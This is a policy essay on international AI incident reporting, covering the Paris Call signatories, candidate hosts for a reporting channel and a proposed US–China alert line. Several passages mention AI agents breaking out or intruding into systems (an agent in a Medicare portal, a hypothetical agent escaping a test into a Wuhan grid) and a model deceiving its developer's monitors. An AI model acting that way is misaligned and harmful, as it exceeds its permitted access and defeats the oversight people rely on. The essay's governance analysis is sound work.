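Official lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's page adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain.

The Canadian list is almost certainly right. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said on 10 November that his government was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach, according to ASCII.jp (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, also counted six countries that evening, hours after the Dutch page appeared. The Dutch page lists the nine governments whose leaders took part in the meeting, so somebody may have mistaken the participants for the signatories. The Call remains open, and more governments may sign.

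The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not.

The ten companies on the Canadian list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign, although their models were also involved in breakouts in 2026. The United States and China did not sign either, though the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

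Five of the six governments that signed the Paris Call had already backed the Finnish and Norwegian call in September, so France was the only new one. The Paris Call's main addition was the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have now endorsed sharing incident information with governments even though the US government has not signed.

The signatory governments have few reports of their own to pass on. Canada does not require developers to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI. In Finland, France and the Netherlands, reports on frontier models go mainly to the EU's AI Office, the only authority in the EU that regularly receives them. The EU had no official representative at the meeting, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

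Japan and Britain still offered to cooperate. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that Japan would work more closely with other countries on risk assessment and information sharing, but that there could be various approaches to oversight. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the AI Security Institute's expertise and planned to make AI a priority of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A proposal at the G20 would reach the two governments that matter most, the United States and China, but would also need their agreement.

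### Is a voluntary start worth having?

Critics of the Paris Call object mainly to its lack of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents, but that "it will never work" without "teeth" and regulators to follow up. The French safety group CeSIA made a similar complaint, Stanciuc reports. The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how effective the commitments can be without the two countries that lead in AI.

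The best argument for starting with a voluntary arrangement is that it's faster, because governments can exchange contact details without waiting for their parliaments. They can then use the first few warnings to work out what a later law should require. A voluntary arrangement can also include companies whose home government stays out. OpenAI can warn the Canadian government about its own model even if the United States hasn't joined the Paris Call, provided that it leaves out personal data and anything under export control.

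There is some evidence that voluntary schemes can attract more companies over time. 春夏冬 reports that the Hiroshima framework had 19 organisations in its first round in April 2025 and 31 in its second version in October 2026. But this growth is too optimistic a guide to voluntary incident reporting, because companies get good publicity from describing their safety procedures and usually don't from describing an escaped agent.

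Martin-Bariteau is right about the Call as it stands. Nobody could show that a signatory had broken its promise on early warning, because the promise has no recipient or deadline. The signatories could fix much of this without a treaty. Each government could publish the address of an office that is always staffed, and each company could promise to write to it within 72 hours of discovering an incident that affects that country. Both could then report each year how many warnings they had sent and received. A company could still break its promise, but the promise would be specific enough to hold it to.

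### Three possible hosts

A permanent channel would need a host to keep the contact list, maintain the categories and store the reports. The Paris Call mentions the institutes' network as a forum for comparing evaluations, but does not name a host for incident sharing. Two possible hosts, the OECD and the network, already exist. A third possibility is a new international body with an incident registry, which about 400 scientists proposed in October 2026.

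| | OECD | Institutes' network | Proposed new body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Mostly high-income countries, including the United States; not China | Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain and the EU; not China | Open to negotiation; could include China |
| Technical skill | Definitions, statistics and policy; does not test frontier models | Strong, because several members test frontier models | Would have to recruit experts |
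| Secure handling | No confidential channel for AI incidents | Some members handle secrets at home; no known common system for reports | Could build one from the start |
| Legal authority | Can adopt binding decisions, but its work on AI incidents is voluntary | None of its own | Whatever its founders gave it |
| Shares incident reports today? | Publishes records based on the news; does not pass confidential reports between governments | No public sign that it does | No, because it does not exist |

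The OECD is the natural place for a taxonomy because it already has definitions and a form, and many governments know its procedures. It also has some experience with confidential reports, since its Nuclear Energy Agency has for decades helped to run a restricted database in which countries share lessons from events at nuclear power plants. AI incidents would need a separate system with different experts, but member governments would already be familiar with the principle of sharing reports confidentially.

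The OECD can adopt binding decisions, but only if every member that does not abstain agrees. The United States, which declined to join the G7 statement, could therefore block a reporting duty there. The OECD also works slowly, by committee and consensus. That pace suits maintaining categories that should rarely change, but not handling alerts, which would require staff on duty at night.

The institutes' network has the best technical staff. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was later renamed. Its founders were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Members have run joint tests to see whether different teams get the same results from the same models. Their staff could understand a technical annex about an escaped agent and check whether other models behave the same way.

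Most of the network's members are not regulators, so they often have no legal right to reports from developers or to confidential reports from the EU. Norway and Bahrain signed the Paris Call but were not among the network's founders, and Finland and the Netherlands were represented only through the EU. The network would need a way to warn countries outside it, since an AI agent can break into a server in a country that has no AI institute.

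In principle, a new body could avoid these problems. Its founders could give it secure premises, a right to question governments, and a membership that includes China. It could also keep a registry that doesn't depend on journalists, which would let it record near misses that never become public. But some of the governments that would have to grant these powers have declined to sign much weaker texts.

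Creating such a body could also take years. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA's statute entered into force in July 1957. By contrast, governments adopted the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents only five months after Chernobyl, in part because the IAEA already existed to receive the notices. A looser body would be quicker to establish. The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009 without a treaty, but the board cannot compel its members to act. A Canadian-style "technology stability board" modeled on it would probably have the same limit.

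Governments could divide the tasks, with the OECD maintaining the categories and the network sending the alerts, since warnings are most useful to people who can test other models for the same fault. To begin, the network would need a duty officer at each institute, a confidentiality agreement and a contact in each country outside the network. A registry is less urgent than alerts, so if governments ever create a new body, it could take over the accumulated records. If the United States stayed out, the other members could still share what they learned from their own developers and from victims, but they would depend on American companies for most warnings about the most capable models.

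## Can the United States and China warn each other?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By early December neither government appeared to have published a threshold for sending a warning, a contact point to receive one, or a procedure for replying. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but the two countries' earlier hotlines often failed because nobody in Beijing would answer.

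### Two accounts of one agreement

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system to China's vice premier, He Lifeng, during trade talks in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters that it would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping endorsed a channel at their Washington summit a few days after the talks.

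The White House and China's Ministry of Commerce described the result differently. The table takes the ministry's account from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and the American account from CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

| | White House | China's Ministry of Commerce |
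|---|---|---|
| Origin | Agreement between the two presidents | Outcome of the trade talks of 20–23 September |
| Name of the forum | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI dialogue |
| Who leads it | Bessent for the US side | He and Bessent, under the existing trade consultations |
| Next session | By November | Before the end of November |

The ministry also counted the September talks as the dialogue's first session. The difference in names is mostly harmless. The link to the trade consultations gives the dialogue senior people and a regular occasion to meet, because He Lifeng and Bessent meet often. But it also means the dialogue could suffer when trade relations do. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, Sky News Arabia reports.

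Neither account defines an incident. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that either government should be able to swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That wording fits a case in which an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese server. It fits less well if somebody in Brazil uses a downloaded Chinese open-weight model to attack an American bank, because Beijing might not know about the attack or be able to stop it. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, emphasised another purpose for the dialogue, jointly preventing "misuse and abuse", according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

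### Did the November session take place?

It is unclear whether the promised session took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported, without naming a source, that the two sides had confirmed a date of 27 November. Three days before that date, the Chinese outlet Caixin still said only that the session was due in November. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the session took place or was postponed. United Daily News also wrote that the September agreement called for a session in the fourth quarter, which would give the two sides until 31 December.

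Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, separately from the meeting that Bessent and He were due to lead. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication on AI safety risks, but the account doesn't mention the incident channel.

Some of what China wanted from the session is public. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited a person on the Chinese negotiating side who wanted the two countries to discuss common grades of risk, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. The person also wanted them to settle which events to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report, and to involve more countries.

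That is a more specific agenda for incident reporting than anything in the Paris Call. It comes from one anonymous official through a state-linked outlet, so it may partly be an attempt to make China look like the more willing partner. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports a different list from Bessent, who expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. One meeting could easily cover both lists, but only the Chinese one contains the details a duty officer would need.

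Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested to Yuyuan Tantian that his state could start cooperating with China first because federal cooperation might be slow. California could usefully compare incident definitions with Chinese officials, but it probably couldn't send them developers' reports, since its law names no foreign recipients.

### The separate understanding on military decisions

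On 20 November Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He called this one of the main achievements of the Shenzhen trip. The agreement limits what armed forces may let AI do. It doesn't require either government to tell the other about an accident, and Bessent didn't present it as part of the channel.

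The understanding is also vague. The Chinese account says only that AI must remain under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the US administration hasn't explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower promise in November 2024, that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

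### What an alert between rivals is for

An alert between allies mainly helps the recipient protect itself, but one between rivals also serves to stop the recipient from mistaking an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche made this argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November, The Straits Times reports. If AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

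Suppose an American company asks an unreleased agent to find weaknesses in a simulated electricity grid. The agent gets onto the internet, finds the control centre of a real grid in Wuhan and mistakes it for part of the exercise. Staff in Wuhan see somebody in Virginia reading their substations' settings, much as a military hacker would when preparing a blackout.

Under China's reporting rules for critical infrastructure, Beijing could learn of the intrusion within an hour and a half, perhaps before Washington does. The table shows how the two governments could use the channel from that point.

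| Time after the break-in | Message | What it must say | What the sender can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Beijing asks Washington | When the intrusion began, which internet addresses it comes from, and a request to stop it | The name of the site and how its staff noticed |
| 2½ hours | Washington acknowledges | That it is checking, and when it will write again | Everything else |
| 4½ hours | Washington explains | That an AI agent under test is responsible, when the company stopped it, every address it used, and what is still unknown | The company's name, the model's abilities and how the agent escaped |
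| 5 hours | Beijing replies | Whether the activity has stopped, and any addresses still active | Its own opinion of who is to blame |
| 7 days | Washington follows up | How the agent entered the grid's network, and what the company has changed | The agent's full record and the company's monitoring methods |

The acknowledgement may be the most valuable of the five messages, even though it contains almost no information. Chinese officials learn from it that someone in Washington is looking for the cause, which gives them a reason to wait before they retaliate.

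An explanation that an incident was an accident has to be believable, but an attacker could give the same explanation. Suppose Beijing initially thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. It expects Washington to send an explanation in 90% of accidents and to falsely claim an accident in 30% of attacks. By Bayes' rule, receiving an explanation would raise Beijing's estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

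Now suppose the message also lists an address that Chinese investigators hadn't found. An honest government might be able to supply one in 60% of accidents, while an attacker would reveal a hidden foothold in perhaps 3% of attacks. The probability of an accident is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.03), or about 95%. The percentages are invented, but the example shows why Washington should send details that Beijing can check and that a real attacker would want to hide.

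The American duty officer also has to be careful about denials. Before writing that no government agency was involved, the officer would have to ask the intelligence services, which might have an unrelated operation in the same network and prefer not to discuss it. It would be safer to write only that the activity Beijing described came from a company's test. If the officer sent a sweeping denial and Beijing later discovered a real operation, Beijing would no longer trust later messages.

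Washington would face a harder choice if it learned of the intrusion first. Nobody in Australia noticed the OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal, and a government might hope that its rival would also miss an intrusion. In the simple model of disclosure used for nuclear and health reporting, a government with a 10% chance of discovery needed to fear a penalty above 80 before it would report. If rivalry doubles the harm from admitting a failure, from 10 to 20, that threshold rises to 170. Retaliation for a supposed attack on a power grid could be that severe, but a rival's anger over a few files of statistics probably wouldn't be. Governments are therefore more likely to use the channel to report serious intrusions than minor ones.

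### Proposed triggers and staff

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, suggested to the broadcaster VOA that an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country might trigger a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also speaking to VOA, expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an accidental cyberattack by an AI system that forces a hospital to close.

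His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson divided potential incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. She didn't propose a minimum level of harm. The table applies the three descriptions to four invented events.

| Event | Triolo | Chan | Sisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent under test opens non-public files on a government website but does no damage | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
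| An agent accidentally shuts down a hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it happens during research |
| Criminals direct an AI model to rob a bank | Probably not, because the agent isn't acting by itself | Yes, if the losses are serious | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer's monitors inside the laboratory | No | No | Yes |

Triolo's trigger suits the channel's main purpose best. In the Wuhan example, no damage has occurred yet when Beijing asks its question, so under a rule that requires serious harm, Washington would have nothing to report when an explanation is most useful. But his trigger could produce many trivial notices, because agents may enter many unimportant websites. The governments could begin with intrusions into government systems and critical infrastructure, and add others later.

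Sisson's category of deliberate attacks raises a different problem, because reporting an attack usually means accusing somebody, whereas an accident alert is meant to keep the other government calm. If one desk handles both, its staff may start to treat every message as an accusation. The two governments already have police and diplomatic contacts for complaints about criminals.

Triolo thinks both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. He also wants technical staff dedicated to the channel, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. The duty staff would therefore need a way to reach both engineers who can identify the agent and the president's office.

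Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that designated contacts, emergency procedures and a classification of incidents would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. In his view, the two governments can set these up before they have strategic trust, as long as they accept that they share certain vulnerabilities. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore pointed out that the proposal gives private companies no role. This would be a serious gap in the Wuhan case, since only the company can find the agent and switch it off. Each desk would need to be able to phone every large developer in its country at any hour.

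*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argues more generally that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". It notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, even though US officials had announced plans for an incident line. The institute also runs CATALINK, a project that aims to build a resilient global communications system to prevent conflicts from starting or escalating. Staff would need such a system if an AI incident had also disabled ordinary networks.

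### Theft, false alarms and revealing admissions

Each government has reasons to distrust what the other sends through the channel. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and the agencies believed the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless.

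If a model from one of the accused companies escaped, a candid technical report might contain evidence that its developer had used the output of American models, which would give Beijing a strong reason to send nothing. An agreement could reduce that risk by limiting the first notices to the time, the affected systems and the steps taken to stop the agent, none of which would show how the developer trained the model.

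The dispute hasn't stopped the two governments from talking. They agreed on the channel less than three weeks after the accusation. In November, Washington tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips and to rented computing power abroad, three days before Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes those restrictions alongside the military understanding. However, willingness to hold a summit is weaker evidence of how the two governments would act in a real emergency, because leaders can prepare for a summit and benefit from it at home.

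A government could also lie through the channel. It could call a deliberate intrusion an accident, or report an invented intrusion to see how quickly the other side could trace it. Requiring checkable details would make a false excuse harder to sustain, and a government that repeatedly reported accidents in its rival's power grids would soon lose credibility. The recipient should also maintain its network defences after every alert, as it would after an alert from an ally. A false query is harder to guard against. A short acknowledgement reveals little, but Beijing would still learn something about American monitoring from how long Washington took to find the agent.

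The fear of revealing capabilities is a stronger reason for silence about some incidents than others. Once an agent has broken into a Chinese control centre, Chinese investigators can already learn much of what it can do from the logs there. If the United States explained the incident, it would also reveal that the hacker was an AI agent. That information is valuable, but it may be worth disclosing to prevent retaliation. When a model deceives its monitors inside an American laboratory, China has no logs and no reason to fear an attack, so disclosure would reveal a great deal without reassuring anyone. The two countries should probably leave such incidents out of a first agreement, although allies would want to hear about them.

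According to EconoTimes, Chan suggests beginning with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. Triolo believes an incident channel could stay useful in periods of high tension, but that its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, is more doubtful. He thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

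### Calls that Beijing did not answer

The United States and China set up a direct line between their presidents in 1998. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake and killed three people. US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts, and President Jiang Zemin didn't speak to President Bill Clinton for a week. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan, and Chinese officials again left American calls unanswered at first.

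In 2008, the two countries agreed to set up a telephone link between their defence ministries. On 4 February 2023, soon after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry later said this was because the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

The equipment wasn't the problem in these cases. Chinese officials may have lacked permission to speak before their leaders had settled on a position, and in 2023 Beijing openly used its refusal to talk as a protest. Beijing has also suspended regular contacts to show displeasure. In August 2022 it cancelled several sets of military talks after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

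Those contacts have since recovered. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and that the two militaries discussed unsafe encounters at sea later that month. They are also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but disagreements among American officials have slowed progress. A line for AI incidents could fail in Washington as well as in Beijing if officials have to settle such disagreements during an emergency.

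China sometimes warns the United States. In September 2024 it notified Washington before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, and the Pentagon welcomed the warning. Beijing chose when to launch and had no mistake to admit, so the warning is only modest evidence of how it would behave after an accident.

### Notices between other rivals

The line that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 has a better record. It carried written messages, which gave each side time to translate and think. On 8 June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. The United States sent carrier aircraft towards it, and President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were going only to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. As in the Wuhan example, an innocent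 action looked hostile, and a short factual message explained it.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war. The word "unexplained" meant that a government didn't have to find the cause before it sent the notice. An AI agreement could include almost the same rule, since engineers may need weeks to understand why an AI agent did something.

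The most durable arrangement between Washington and Moscow covers planned events. Since 1988 each has told the other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, giving the planned date, launch area and expected impact area. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, it said it would continue these notices. Both sides benefit from each notice because an unannounced launch could look like the start of a war. Each also has satellites to check whether the other is complying.

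A notice can still fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket after notifying Russia in advance, but the information didn't reach the Russian radar crews. They saw what looked like it might be a missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. In an AI emergency, the message would likewise have to get from the diplomats who received it to the people monitoring the damaged network.

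Rivals also tend to report only the events they have agreed to report. India and Pakistan notify each other before testing ballistic missiles, but their agreement covers only those tests. When India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022, it took two days to acknowledge the accident publicly, and Pakistan complained that India had not informed it at once.

AI has no close equivalent to a scheduled missile launch, so the duty officers would need another reason to write to each other when nothing is wrong. Washington and Moscow tested their line every hour. The AI desks could exchange a test message every day and a short account of already public incidents every month. Officials would get used to answering without asking their leaders each time, and neither government would have to reveal a secret. The experts who spoke to VOA thought even an initial exchange about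 recent incidents and safety practices would show that both governments were serious about keeping the channel open.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. They could use the meeting to name the two desks and authorise both to acknowledge a message within 30 minutes without political approval.
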